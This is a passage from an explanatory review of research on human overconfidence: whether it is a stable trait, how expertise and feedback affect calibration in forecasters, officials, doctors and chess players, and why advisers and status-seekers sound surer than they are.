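Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, tested whether people who are overconfident on one task are overconfident on others. They gave 381 baseball fans three tasks of ten questions each: predicting the winners of upcoming Major League games, solving visual reasoning puzzles called Raven's matrices, and guessing the weights of people in photographs, where a guess within ten pounds counted as correct. After each task, the fans estimated their own score and the average score, then guessed what percentage of participants had got each score from 0 to 10. The researchers used these answers to calculate overestimation, overplacement and overprecision.

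How much the fans overestimated their scores on one task did little to predict how much they overestimated them on another. The correlation was 0.22 between baseball and the puzzles, 0.15 between baseball and weights, and −0.01 between the puzzles and weights. Overplacement was no more consistent across tasks, but overprecision was much more consistent.

| Average correlation | Overestimation | Overplacement | Overprecision |
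|---|---|---|---|
| Between tasks, first session | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Between tasks, ten months later | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| Same task, one week apart | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.49 |

The middle row comes from 138 of the fans, who returned ten months later for the same three tasks and a fourth. Li and colleagues found nine correlations between the fans' results on the original tasks in the two sessions, ranging only from 0.17 to 0.46. Scores on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking, which the fans also took twice, correlated at 0.71. The last row comes from 135 football fans who predicted ten games in each of two successive weeks. Their estimates of their own scores correlated at 0.46 and their actual scores at only 0.14, so most of the consistency came from their confidence.

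Miscalibration depended much more on the type of task than on the person. On average, the baseball fans underestimated their puzzle score by 0.18 and overestimated their weight-guessing score by 3.56. They thought they had guessed more than five weights correctly, but had guessed fewer than two.

Overprecision seems to be the exception, but the correlation of 0.68 needs careful interpretation. Li and colleagues calculated overprecision by comparing the spread of scores a person imagined with the real spread. The real spread is the same for everyone who does a task, so the correlation depends only on how widely people spread their guesses, with no adjustment for each person's accuracy. The fans also weren't overprecise on average. In the first session, the variance of the baseball scores they imagined averaged 5.58, while the true variance was about 2.4. Some people consistently spread their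 percentages more narrowly than others, which could reflect greater certainty or just a habit of moving fewer sliders.

Two further experiments tested whether people who seem certain by one measure also seem certain by another. In one, 242 people identified objects in blurred images, estimated their scores, and then reported how sure they were of the estimate in four ways. They rated their certainty from 1 to 7, bet up to a dollar on being within one point, gave a range that they were 90% sure contained their score, and assigned a probability to every possible score. The four measures correlated at only 0.11 on average. Li and colleagues also simulated people who held a single coherent belief but answered about as erratically as the real participants, and the simulated people's measures correlated at 0.46. In the other experiment, 163 basketball fans predicted the result of a championship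 game, and the same four measures correlated at 0.20.

Some of this disagreement has little to do with certainty. For example, people who dislike gambling may bet little on something they think is almost certain. But Li and colleagues suspect that most people have only a vague sense of how certain they are and improvise an answer to fit the question. If so, the people who seem confident when asked "would you bet on it?" may not be the same people who seem confident when asked "how sure are you, from one to seven?"

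Li and colleagues describe their evidence as mixed. Moore was blunter in an interview with the Center for Open Science, saying the results did not support the common intuition that overconfidence is a personality trait.

### Why subtracting accuracy adds noise

A real trait might not show up in these correlations because of how researchers usually calculate overestimation. They subtract a person's actual score from their estimated score. A score on ten questions depends partly on luck, so subtracting it adds that luck to the measure.

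Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, tried to avoid the problem with a task on which people have little idea how they are doing. They flashed blurred images for a fraction of a second and asked what each one showed, such as a chimpanzee or a baseball player. After ten images, people estimated how many they had got right beyond what guessing would achieve. The average score was about 5.9 out of 10, slightly better than chance, and people who gave higher estimates hadn't scored any higher. Binnendyk and Pennycook argue that a high estimate on such a task reflects a general tendency to think well of one's own abilities.

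In a follow-up, about 250 people did the task twice, 15 days apart, with different images. Between the two sessions, their estimates correlated at 0.54 and their actual scores at 0.05. The difference between estimate and score correlated at 0.35.

A little algebra shows why. Suppose people's estimates have variance *u* and correlate at *r* between two sessions. Suppose their scores have variance *w*, are unrelated to the estimates, and are pure luck. The difference between estimate and score then correlates between sessions at

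*r* × *u*/(*u* + *w*).

When *r* is 0.54, the correlation drops to 0.27 if scores and estimates have equal variance, and to 0.36 if scores have half the variance of estimates. People's confidence is equally stable in both cases.

Asking more questions also makes measures of confidence more reliable. In a second follow-up, people rated their confidence after every image, and their average ratings correlated at 0.77 over 15 days, which is about as stable as some established psychological questionnaires. Li and colleagues' participants estimated their score only once per task, and the researchers acknowledge that single answers are less reliable than scales with many items. This put the overconfidence measure at some disadvantage in their comparison with the open-mindedness questionnaire.

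Still, leaving accuracy out works only when everyone has about the same chance of being right. Some people are better than others at the reasoning puzzles, and a high estimate from a skilled person may be correct. Li and colleagues reply that overconfidence is by definition a comparison of belief with truth, so researchers have to adjust for accuracy. This seems right for any task that requires skill, which includes most of what people ask one another about.

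Subtracting people's actual scores from their estimates can also make a trait look stronger than it is. Someone who is bad at both arithmetic and logic but guesses an average score on each test will appear overconfident on both because their scores are low, even if their confidence is ordinary. On a numeracy test, Binnendyk and Pennycook found that overestimating one's score correlated weakly with belief in conspiracy theories, at 0.13. But the estimates themselves correlated with those beliefs at −0.11 and actual scores at −0.24, so the link came mainly from poor performance. On the blurred images, where performance had little to do with the link, estimates correlated with belief in conspiracy theories at 0.34.

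### Combining many tasks

Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, analysed many measures of overconfidence together and found "substantial evidence" of a trait, which they call core overconfidence. They agree that single measures correlate only modestly. The trait was stable over short and long periods and was common to overestimation, overplacement and overprecision. It also persisted when the researchers chose tasks so that people's accuracy on one was as unrelated as possible to their accuracy on the others, so a general lack of ability can't easily explain it. Binnendyk and Pennycook report that in the same team's 2023 research, the three forms correlated at 0.22 to 0.59 on questions about geography, history, literature and science.

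Combining tasks reveals what single correlations hide because the influences specific to each task tend to cancel out. If any two tasks correlate at *r*, the average over *k* tasks correlates with the average over another *k* tasks at

*kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.12 between tasks for overestimation. At that level, averages over ten tasks would correlate at 0.58, and averages over thirty at 0.80. A researcher with thirty tasks could therefore rank people quite reliably, but could tell almost nothing from any two of them.

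The two sides therefore disagree less about the data than it seems. If a single trait produces the correlation of 0.12, it accounts for about 12% of the differences between people on any one task, and the other 88% comes from the task, the person's knowledge of it, and chance. The trait would correlate with overestimation on one task at about 0.35 (the square root of 0.12), not far below the 0.4 that Li and colleagues cite as typical for personality traits and related behaviour. Whether to call this a trait is partly a matter of taste, but 12% is clearly too little to judge someone from a single occasion.

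In *Is Overconfidence a Trait?*, two teams from opposing sides of the debate agreed on the critical tests and registered their predictions before collecting data, an arrangement called an adversarial collaboration. They gave 942 American adults new tasks on which performance was ostensibly random, so nobody had much reason to expect to do better than anyone else. People who were confident on one task tended to be confident on the others, both in the raw correlations and in a statistical model used to test for a common factor. The teams concluded that overconfidence "might be a trait".

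Li, Hale and Moore, who all took part in the collaboration, later pointed out that it had relied on one method, asking people for the probability that each answer was right. Someone who habitually gives high percentages would look overconfident on every task. The experiments with bets and ranges suggest that the same person might not look overconfident by another measure. The collaboration provides strong evidence that some people expect to do well without good reason, but it doesn't show how much that expectation matters when they are answering questions they know something about.

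### Whether resolution is stable

These studies measure how confident people are overall, which a listener can correct for by discounting that confidence. It would be more useful to know whether some people are consistently bad at sensing their own mistakes.

Rahnev compared 17 measures of resolution and found that most were unreliable from one day to the next. With 100 answers per person, scores from odd- and even-numbered answers were similar. But across days, even with as many as 400 answers a day, 12 of the 17 measures had a reliability below 0.5, which is commonly considered poor. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′, which adjusts for how well people did on the task, had a reliability of 0.42 with 400 answers a day and 0.23 with 100.

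The two results are compatible, because someone's odd and even answers come from the same sitting. If a person is tired that day, or has settled on an unhelpful way of using the confidence scale, that affects both halves equally. The measures can therefore correctly describe how well someone's confidence tracked their accuracy on one day without predicting how well it will on another.

The AUC and four other measures did better, with stability across days between 0.63 and 0.75. But none of the five adjusts for how easy a person finds the task, and people's accuracy on the task was also very stable, at 0.84. Someone who finds a task easy every day will have a high AUC every day, even if they aren't unusually self-aware. All the results on stability come from one group of 70 people, although Rahnev cites a smaller study with similar results.

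Researchers have argued for longer about whether resolution carries over from one kind of task to another. In *Relating inter-individual differences in metacognitive performance on different perceptual tasks*, people looked for a pattern that stood out by its contrast in one task and by its orientation in another. Those whose confidence tracked their accuracy well in one task tended to do so in the other, even though their performance changed considerably between tasks. But the two tasks were very similar, and most studies that compared less similar abilities, such as vision and memory, found no significant correlation. Mazancieux and colleagues suspected that these studies had too few participants, or used tasks that differed too much in structure and difficulty, to detect a common ability.

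Larger studies have since found a weak general ability. *Metacognition in Decision-Making Across Domains and Modalities* combines ten tasks from three studies in Denmark and Poland, with between 253 and 547 participants. Its results fit such an ability, with separate components for perceptual and cognitive tasks. Correlations were higher when the researchers estimated everyone's resolution together in one statistical model, which accounts for the uncertainty in each person's result. This helps for much the same reason that combining tasks helps when measuring overconfidence.

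*Domain Generality in Metacognitive Ability* (2025) found somewhat stronger evidence for a stable trait. Its participants made judgments about images, memories, nutrition and the world economy. The researchers adjusted question difficulty to each person and registered their own predictions in advance. Up to 15–20% of the differences between people were shared across domains, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.4.

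The lowest correlation was between nutrition and economics, the two factual subjects, even though the tasks looked alike and were equally difficult. The researchers suggest that people may have different expectations about how much they know in each field. False beliefs could also explain the low correlation, because they make a wrong answer feel as certain as a right one. Someone may hold many false beliefs about food and few about trade, which would make their confidence much more useful on trade than on food. This is a problem for listeners, because most advice concerns factual knowledge.

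### Genes, sex, age and personality

If overconfidence is partly a stable trait, it may be partly inherited. Dooley, Kettlewell and Tymula (2025), in *Heritability of different measures of overconfidence*, studied 560 pairs of Australian twins, who solved ten puzzles and estimated their scores and ranks. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half on average, so if genes affect overconfidence, identical twins should resemble each other more. Identical twins were more alike in both overestimation of their scores (a correlation of 0.11, compared with −0.02 for fraternal twins) and overplacement of their ranks (0.31, compared with 0.11).

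After adjusting for performance, Dooley and colleagues estimated that genes account for about 19% of the differences between people in overestimation and 17% in overplacement. Without the adjustment, the figures were 10% and 29%, so the estimates depend a good deal on whether performance is taken into account. They are roughly in line with two earlier studies, one of Swedish adults and one of Texan children. Growing up in the same family seemed to make little difference. Most of the variation came from circumstances unique to each twin, but that category also includes measurement error, which is large when people take one short test. Genes may therefore explain a larger share of the stable differences in overconfidence than these estimates suggest.

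Dooley and colleagues also found signs that the genes that increase overplacement decrease overestimation, which would be unexpected if both came from one general trait. They warn that this estimate is imprecise.

Men tend to be more confident than women. In Li and colleagues' study, men ranked themselves higher relative to others than women did on all three tasks. But they also did better on baseball and the puzzles, so they overplaced themselves significantly more only on weight guessing. Ten months later, men also overestimated themselves more than women on weights and on a blurred-image task. In Binnendyk and Pennycook's four combined samples, about 1,290 people, men thought they had identified 2.19 images beyond chance and women 1.88. The difference is statistically significant but small compared with the differences within each sex. If the estimates follow bell curves, a randomly chosen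 man would give a higher estimate than a randomly chosen woman only about 55% of the time.

Overconfidence is less related to age than the stereotype of brash youth suggests. In *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, Prims and Moore (2017) found little evidence that age was related to overestimation or overplacement. Older people were more certain that their judgments were correct, but the difference was largest when people stated probabilities and disappeared when they gave ranges. Li and colleagues found that older baseball fans overestimated their skill at guessing weights more than younger fans did, but did not find this again when they repeated the study.

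Evidence on personality is also mixed. Lawson and colleagues report that narcissism is related to core overconfidence, and Binnendyk and Pennycook found a correlation of 0.16 between narcissism and estimates on the blurred images, but Li and colleagues found no consistent relationship. The link with open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own views, is somewhat better supported. Open-minded thinking correlated at −0.24 with estimates on the blurred images, and Li and colleagues consider it the trait most likely to be related to overconfidence, if any is.

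Open-minded people may be less overconfident because they are more accurate rather than less confident. On Li and colleagues' puzzles, they overestimated their scores less, but they also scored higher, and their estimates were no lower than other people's. More generally, Lawson and colleagues found that the traits they studied were usually related to overconfidence through either confidence or accuracy, but not both. Li and colleagues add that testing so many correlations will turn up some that are significant by chance.

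### Judging a person from one subject

These correlations allow a rough estimate of how much a listener can infer. Suppose someone overestimates their performance on one task by one standard deviation more than average, which puts them ahead of about 84% of people. If overestimation correlates at 0.12 between tasks, the chance that they are also above average on a different task is about 55%, hardly better than a coin toss. For the same task a week later, with a correlation of 0.29, the chance is about 62%. For resolution, even a correlation of 0.4 between subjects gives only about 67%. (All three figures assume bell curves.)

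A listener may also blame a person's character for overconfidence that comes from the difficulty of the task. Roughly nine in ten of the baseball fans probably overestimated their scores on weight guessing. Someone who watched one of them do it might have thought him conceited, when almost anyone would have made the same mistake. A few confident errors are even weaker evidence about character, since they could also be bad luck. Before judging someone's character, it helps to know how other people do on the same questions.

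Keeping a separate record for each subject is therefore safer. If an accountant is too sure about tax law, that is a reason to discount their views on it, but a weak reason to discount their views on pensions and almost no reason to discount their views on films. Overconfidence on dozens of unrelated subjects, however, can reveal a general tendency. But if the correlation between tasks is 0.12, even someone who knew that tendency perfectly could predict only about an eighth of the variation in overestimation on the next subject.

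## What expertise and feedback do to confidence

Experts are usually right more often than beginners, so they have good reason to be more confident. But their confidence is useful only if it matches their accuracy, and they can't easily tell whether it does without learning how their past judgments turned out. Professions vary greatly in how often, how soon and how clearly people find this out.

### Frequent and prompt feedback

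Weather forecasters get some of the best feedback of any profession. According to *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984), the US National Weather Service began a nationwide programme in 1965 in which forecasters routinely told the public the chance of rain. Murphy and Winkler reviewed American results in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977) and concluded that such forecasts could be well calibrated.

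Frequent forecasts make errors in confidence easy to see. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on 100 days and it rains on 60 of them. If the forecasts were calibrated and the days independent, the number of rainy days would nearly always be between 72 and 88, so the forecaster is clearly overconfident. Someone who makes only ten such forecasts and is right six times learns much less, because a perfectly calibrated person would be right six or fewer times in about one of every eight sets of ten.

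Quick feedback helps because forecasters still remember why they chose a number and can adjust the next one. Scores make it harder to remember only the successes. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts tend to take full credit for judgments that look wise afterwards and explain away their failures. Explaining away a failure is difficult when a forecaster has written down a 90% chance of rain and the day stays dry.

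In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) say they think being scored against a clear standard is crucial to weather forecasters' calibration, and they strongly suspect that regular feedback matters too. Comparing weather forecasters with other professions can't prove this, because weather forecasters also have good instruments, long records and similar situations to learn from.

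### Officials whose judgments nobody scores

National security officials get almost no feedback of this kind. They rarely state probabilities, the most important events are rare, and many of their judgments are secret. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials studying at four military colleges. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each official assessed 30 to 40 statements, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and estimated the chance that each was true. They made 63,130 judgments.

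When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. Even when they were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering "50%" to everything.

The officials did have some useful knowledge. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, compared with 32% for those they gave a 10% chance. But overconfidence can cancel the value of such knowledge. An official who used only these two figures, equally often, and was right as often as the group would have a Brier score of about 0.310, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering "50%". A listener who replaced "90%" with 57% and "10%" with 32% would lower the score to about 0.231.

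Professional experience seems to have helped little. Friedman found that 775 people recruited online, who took the same survey as one group of officials, were about as overconfident as the officials. But the officials answered quickly and alone, so the surveys measured their intuitions rather than their finished work. Friedman cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes that found 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit to be underconfident.

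The officials also tended to believe whatever statement they read. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. Only one of these statements can be true, so the average answers should add up to no more than 100%. Across 280 such questions, the total averaged 110% and exceeded 100% for 244. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement might be true than how it might be false. Asking an adviser about only one possibility can therefore raise their confidence in it, so it is better to ask about several at once.

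Friedman also tested training that took about two minutes. Before the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials read that earlier groups had been overconfident, saw a calibration curve of those groups' answers, and learned that nearly everyone would have scored better by being less certain. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 officials who didn't see this material.

About 91% of the improvement came from greater caution. The average distance between the officials' answers and 50% fell from 28 points to 23. Moving every answer towards 50% can improve calibration without changing their order, so the training probably did little for resolution. Even the trained officials would have scored better by answering "50%" to every question. Each official took only one survey, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasted.

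### Forecasts that take years to check

Economic forecasters get clear feedback, but they may wait a long time for it. The Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters asks economists every quarter for the probability that growth or inflation will fall within each of several ranges. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports that Campbell and Moore studied 16,559 of these forecasts, made since 1968, and found that the forecasters were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time.

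The forecasters showed little bias towards good news, so their main fault was overprecision. More experienced forecasters were right more often but also more prone to overconfidence, which offset the gain.

These averages can hide differences between forecasts for the next few months and forecasts for the next two years. Marco Del Negro, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared the two in *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), using the survey's forecasts from 1982 to 2022. For each forecast, Del Negro estimated the variance, a measure of how widely the forecaster had spread the probabilities, and divided the squared error by it. The result should average 1 if forecasters judge their uncertainty correctly.

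For forecasts one to two years ahead, the ratio was between 2 and 4, meaning errors were roughly 1.4 to 2 times as large as the forecasters had allowed for. For forecasts less than a year ahead, it was below 1, so forecasters allowed slightly too much room for error. The long-range estimates are imprecise. Overconfidence about growth was statistically significant only at horizons of more than six quarters, and overconfidence about inflation was not significant at any horizon.

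This doesn't necessarily contradict Campbell and Moore's result. They counted how often the actual figure fell within the range forecasters chose, so a figure just outside that range counted as a complete miss. Del Negro measured the size of the miss, so a near miss counted as a small error.

Liberty Street Economics' *Can Professional Forecasters Predict Uncertain Times?* (2024) tests whether forecasters make larger errors when they say they are less certain. Del Negro measured how closely the size of errors followed changes in stated uncertainty. A value of 1 means the two rise in proportion, and 0 means they are unrelated. For growth forecasts more than five quarters ahead, the values were small and statistically indistinguishable from 0, but for those three quarters ahead or less, they were indistinguishable from 1.

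For inflation, the long-range values were between 0.2 and 0.5, which means that a forecaster who is 50% more uncertain makes errors only about 8% to 22% larger. So long-range forecasters tend to be too sure on average, at least about growth, and their stated uncertainty is little or no help in predicting which forecasts will miss by most.

Slow feedback may be part of the reason, but forecasters also have more information at short range. By the last quarter, they already know much of what has happened to the economy that year. Del Negro also cites research suggesting that forecasters rely more on their own differing models and prior beliefs when they look further ahead.

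Tetlock's survey of political experts, published in 2005, shows a similar pattern. Moore and colleagues report that these experts were overconfident by 12 percentage points on average. They were overconfident by more than 20 points in long-term forecasts within their own fields, and by about 3 points in short-term forecasts outside them. Because these two figures differ in both time span and subject, they don't show that expertise itself made the experts overconfident. But people who made forecasts outside their own field were no less accurate than those who claimed expertise in the subject.

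### Diagnoses that seem equally certain

Doctors may never learn that a diagnosis was wrong, because the patient recovers anyway or goes to another doctor. Aiyer, Higham and Yeung note in *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare* that clinicians who get no clear feedback may carry on as if they had been right. They reviewed 77 studies of confidence in diagnosis and concluded that clinicians' confidence was not well calibrated, regardless of their experience.

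In a 2013 study, Meyer and colleagues asked 118 American general internists to diagnose four written cases, two easier and two harder, and to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The doctors correctly diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. Hardeep Singh, one of the researchers, says in CRICO's *Bold and Wrong* that the doctors' certainty was very high on cases where it should have been very low.

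Subtracting a fixed amount from these ratings would not have made them safe to rely on. If we treat 7.2 as 72% and 6.4 as 64%, a patient who subtracted 17 points would trust the easier diagnoses about the right amount. But the harder ones would still seem to have a 47% chance of being right, about eight times the true figure. The patient would need to know which cases were hard, and the doctors' confidence gave little indication of that.

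The study is limited because each doctor saw only four cases, a rating out of ten isn't exactly a probability, and a case that almost every doctor gets wrong may resemble a trick question. In *Physicians’ metacognition in medical decision-making*, Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues (2025) gave 52 French physicians a larger and more balanced set of cases. The physicians read descriptions of 60 patients with headaches, decided whether each needed urgent investigation, and rated their confidence from guessing to certainty. The researchers used official guidelines to determine the right answers.

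On average, the physicians were right 78.6% of the time, but their confidence was 87.5%. They were typically about 4 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, so their confidence was of some use. But the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ was about 0.6, so their confidence failed to reflect roughly 40% of the available evidence.

These physicians also failed to lower their confidence on harder cases. Typically, about 58% of them were right on descriptions with exactly one warning sign, compared with about 87% on descriptions with none or several. Their average confidence didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of description.

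More overconfident physicians tended to have weaker resolution, with a correlation of −0.45. This may partly reflect the confidence scale, because someone who is nearly certain of every answer has little room to be surer of the right ones. Lakhlifi and colleagues found no effect of seniority on overconfidence or resolution, although 52 people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

At the end, the physicians underestimated their total scores by about 10 points on average. So a doctor who admits to making many mistakes may still be too sure about each patient.

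Aiyer and colleagues cite studies in which experienced clinicians were better at recognising complex cases and adjusting their confidence, which is an improvement in resolution. In other studies, feedback during training and explicit instructions to consider alternative diagnoses improved calibration. Asking clinicians to reflect on their decisions did not seem to help.

### Chess players who know their ratings

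Tournament chess players get frequent, precise and public feedback through their Elo ratings, which rise or fall according to their results and the strength of their opponents. Heck and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, surveyed 3,388 rated players from 22 countries. On average, the players had competed in tournaments for 18.8 years and estimated their ability at 89 points above their actual ratings.

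The Elo formula shows how large this error is. A player who is 89 points stronger than an opponent should win a share of the points equal to

1/(1 + 10^(−89/400)) = 0.625.

The average player therefore expected to win about five points for every three that an equally rated opponent won, which can't be right for both players.

Improvement can't easily explain most of the gap between the players' ratings and the ratings they claimed. Ratings lag behind when players improve, so some of those who claimed a higher rating may have been right about their current strength or predicting where they would soon be. In either case, their ratings should have risen towards their claims, but a year later only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed. Some of the others may have needed more games or time. The overconfident players weren't all children or beginners either, since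 Heck and colleagues found the same pattern in every social and demographic group they studied.

Low-rated players overestimated themselves most, and top-rated players were well calibrated. Regression to the mean could explain some of this difference, but alone it would make the top players underrate themselves and wouldn't make the group overrate itself on average.

Good feedback about ability is evidently not enough to remove overconfidence. One possible reason is that a chess rating measures a player's results, not the player's beliefs about them. A player who privately thinks "I'm really 89 points better than this" loses no points for it, and can blame a defeat on tiredness or bad luck. A weather forecaster who says "90%", by contrast, gets feedback on that figure. Heck and colleagues' survey also concerns players' overall ability, not their resolution.

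### What training, teamwork and scoring improve

The Good Judgment Project gave ordinary forecasters much of the feedback that weather forecasters get. It competed in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, which asked questions such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a certain date. Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 volunteers made on 344 questions over three years.

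The volunteers had to give a probability for every possible outcome, which discouraged them from considering only one. They could revise their forecasts at any time, and they regularly received Brier scores, which determined their leaderboard rankings. On average, they were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and that outcome happened 63.3% of the time.

Moore and colleagues compare these volunteers to weather forecasters, whose average Brier score for next-day rain was 0.13. The volunteers averaged 0.14 in the last week of each question and 0.10 on the last day. But these scores don't show that the two groups were equally skilled, because the questions were different and some of the volunteers' questions were probably almost settled by then.

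The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour of training. The training advised people to find out how often similar events had happened, average different opinions and use statistical models where they could. It also warned them about overconfidence and excessive caution, and included a quiz with feedback on their confidence.

| Group | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
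|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training roughly halved overconfidence among people who worked alone, mostly by lowering their confidence, and the effect lasted through the forecasting year. Teamwork raised people's accuracy more than their confidence. The teamwork result may not apply to ordinary workplace teams, where people often want to get along or impress one another. The project's teams existed only to make accurate forecasts, and their members never met in person.

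These averages show that both remedies improved calibration in the large, but not whether they improved resolution. In a 2014 analysis of the tournament's first two years, Mellers and colleagues found that training and teamwork each improved both calibration and resolution. Friedman's two-minute warning gave officials no new way to tell a true statement from a false one. But looking up how often similar events have happened, or hearing a teammate's evidence, gives people a reason to be surer of some forecasts than others.

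The volunteers' forecasts generally came true more often when the volunteers were more confident, except at the very top of the scale. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time, but those made with complete certainty, which made up 7.8% of all forecasts, came true only 84% of the time. Extremely confident forecasts did worst when people made them soon after a question opened.

The tournament provides less evidence about scoring, because it had no unscored group for comparison. The volunteers were well calibrated from the start, even those who worked alone without training, and those with two or three years of experience were no better calibrated than those with one. If they had needed feedback to learn calibration, they should have improved over time. Knowing that they would be scored may have made them careful from the start, or the project may have attracted unusually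 careful people.

The tournament also does not show whether scoring improves resolution, as feedback did in Baranski and Petrusic's laboratory experiment. But their participants repeatedly made the same kind of visual comparison, while the tournament's volunteers forecast elections, wars and diplomatic votes.

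## Why people sound surer than they are

People who privately doubt some of their answers may still state all of them with the same assurance. Exaggeration matters less to a listener when the speaker still sounds surer of strong answers than of weak ones. Adviser D exaggerated in this way, and a listener with D's record could correct for it. But if adviser C, who was rightly surer of 60 answers than of the other 40, had said "95%" about all of them, a listener could not tell from any record which 40 C had doubted.

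Admitting doubt only occasionally doesn't help much. Suppose C admits doubt about ten of the 40 weak answers, picked at random, and says "95%" about the other 90 answers. On average, 82.5% of those 90 will be right. Murphy's measure of resolution falls from 0.034 to 0.006, so hiding three-quarters of the doubts removes five-sixths of the useful information.

### Exaggerating to win customers

Alex Van Zant's *Strategically Overconfident (to a Fault)* (2021) combined four experiments with a survey of professional advisers. People giving advice expressed more overconfidence than people making decisions in private. Advisers deliberately expressed more confidence to others than they privately felt when they knew their competence would be judged and when looking competent served their interests. Van Zant found that neither self-deception nor a sincere wish to help explained the exaggeration, which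 continued even after the people receiving the advice had punished it.

These advisers' private estimates were therefore more accurate than the ones they gave. Exaggeration can also hide differences between answers, because confidence can't go above 100%. An adviser who adds 20 points to every figure will say "100%" whether they are privately 80%, 90% or 100% sure.

Competition makes overconfidence worse. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011), Radzevick and Moore had some advisers compete to sell their advice and paired others with a single customer. Both groups were overconfident, and overconfidence helped them sell, but the competing advisers were more overconfident. In a third experiment, competition had this effect even when some advisers were better than others.

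Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, which reposts a press account of Moore's research, describes an experiment in which advisers increasingly exaggerated their confidence. Customers had to guess people's weights, and before buying advice they could see how confident each adviser was but not what the adviser had guessed. The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. This didn't happen when customers could only accept or refuse a single adviser.

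Competing forecasters may exaggerate even if their customers care only about accuracy. LeCompte, writing on an investment research site, summarises a 2007 model by Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler in which forecasters who want to outperform one another rationally state extreme probabilities. For example, two forecasters both think the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%, and a client will hire whichever gets the lower (better) Brier score. One says "70%" and the other says "100%". If it rains, the exaggerator scores 0 and the honest forecaster 0.09. If it stays dry, they score 1 and 0.49. The exaggerator's expected score is worse (0.30 against 0.21), but they have a 70% chance of getting the job.

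The same reasoning applies whenever both forecasters think rain is more likely than not. A forecaster in this contest does best to say "100%" whether they think the chance is 60% or 90%, so the client can't tell the two apart. The Brier score rewards honesty when forecasters want the lowest score they can get, but not when they only want to beat a rival.

### Status and imitation

Confidence can also win people respect. In *A Status-Enhancement Account of Overconfidence* (2012), Cameron Anderson and colleagues reported six studies of people who overrated themselves relative to others. These people gained higher status in their groups, partly because their behavior made them look competent. People who wanted status more were also more overconfident, and raising people's desire for status in an experiment made them more overconfident.

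This advantage can last even after a group learns how good its members really are. In the three studies in *When Overconfidence Is Revealed to Others* (2013), Jessica Kennedy, Anderson and Moore found that groups still viewed members positively after learning that those members had been overconfident. Van Zant's advisers did face punishment, so the consequences of being found out evidently depend on the setting, but people can't count on it to make their colleagues modest.

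*Desire for status is positively associated with overconfidence* (2026), a replication with plans registered in advance, again found that people who want status more tend to be more overconfident. The link was modest, with people whose desire for status was one standard deviation higher tending to be 0.19 standard deviations more overconfident, or 0.31 on a second measure of the desire. A follow-up experiment placed people in either a competitive or a cooperative group. Competition increased their desire for status, and those with a stronger desire were more overconfident, but competition had no direct effect on overconfidence. The evidence that wanting status causes overconfidence is therefore weaker than the evidence that the two go together.

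These studies are about how highly people rank themselves, and some participants may have believed their own rankings. If so, the desire for status makes people feel more confident as well as sound more confident. Asking people for their opinion in private may reveal doubts they were hiding to look good, but it won't help when they feel no doubt.

People also pick up overconfidence from one another. Cheng, Anderson and Tenney (2021), in *The Social Transmission of Overconfidence*, describe six studies, again of overplacement. When the researchers randomly paired people to work together, partners came to overrate their performance to a similar degree. In a controlled experiment, seeing overconfident peers made people more overconfident. The effect lasted for days, carried over to other tasks and spread from one person to a second and then a third. Participants picked up overconfidence only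 from members of their own group, and they did not report noticing the effect.

The result could have gone the other way, since earlier research had found that people often become more deferential around an assertive person. A 1993 experiment by Paul Paese and Maryellen Kinnaly had suggested that overconfidence spreads. Participants took a knowledge test, saw the answers of an invented peer who was very sure and often wrong, and then took the test again. They became more overconfident, but they had also copied many of the peer's answers. As Cheng and colleagues point out, they may have been expressing trust in the peer rather than in themselves.

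If confidence spreads through a team, the fact that everyone sounds sure is weaker evidence that they are right than it seems. Five colleagues who all sound sure may have become sure independently, or four may have copied the fifth. Cheng and colleagues studied how people rank themselves, so their work doesn't show whether copying others' confidence also makes people worse at telling their good answers from their bad ones.

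### What "likely" means

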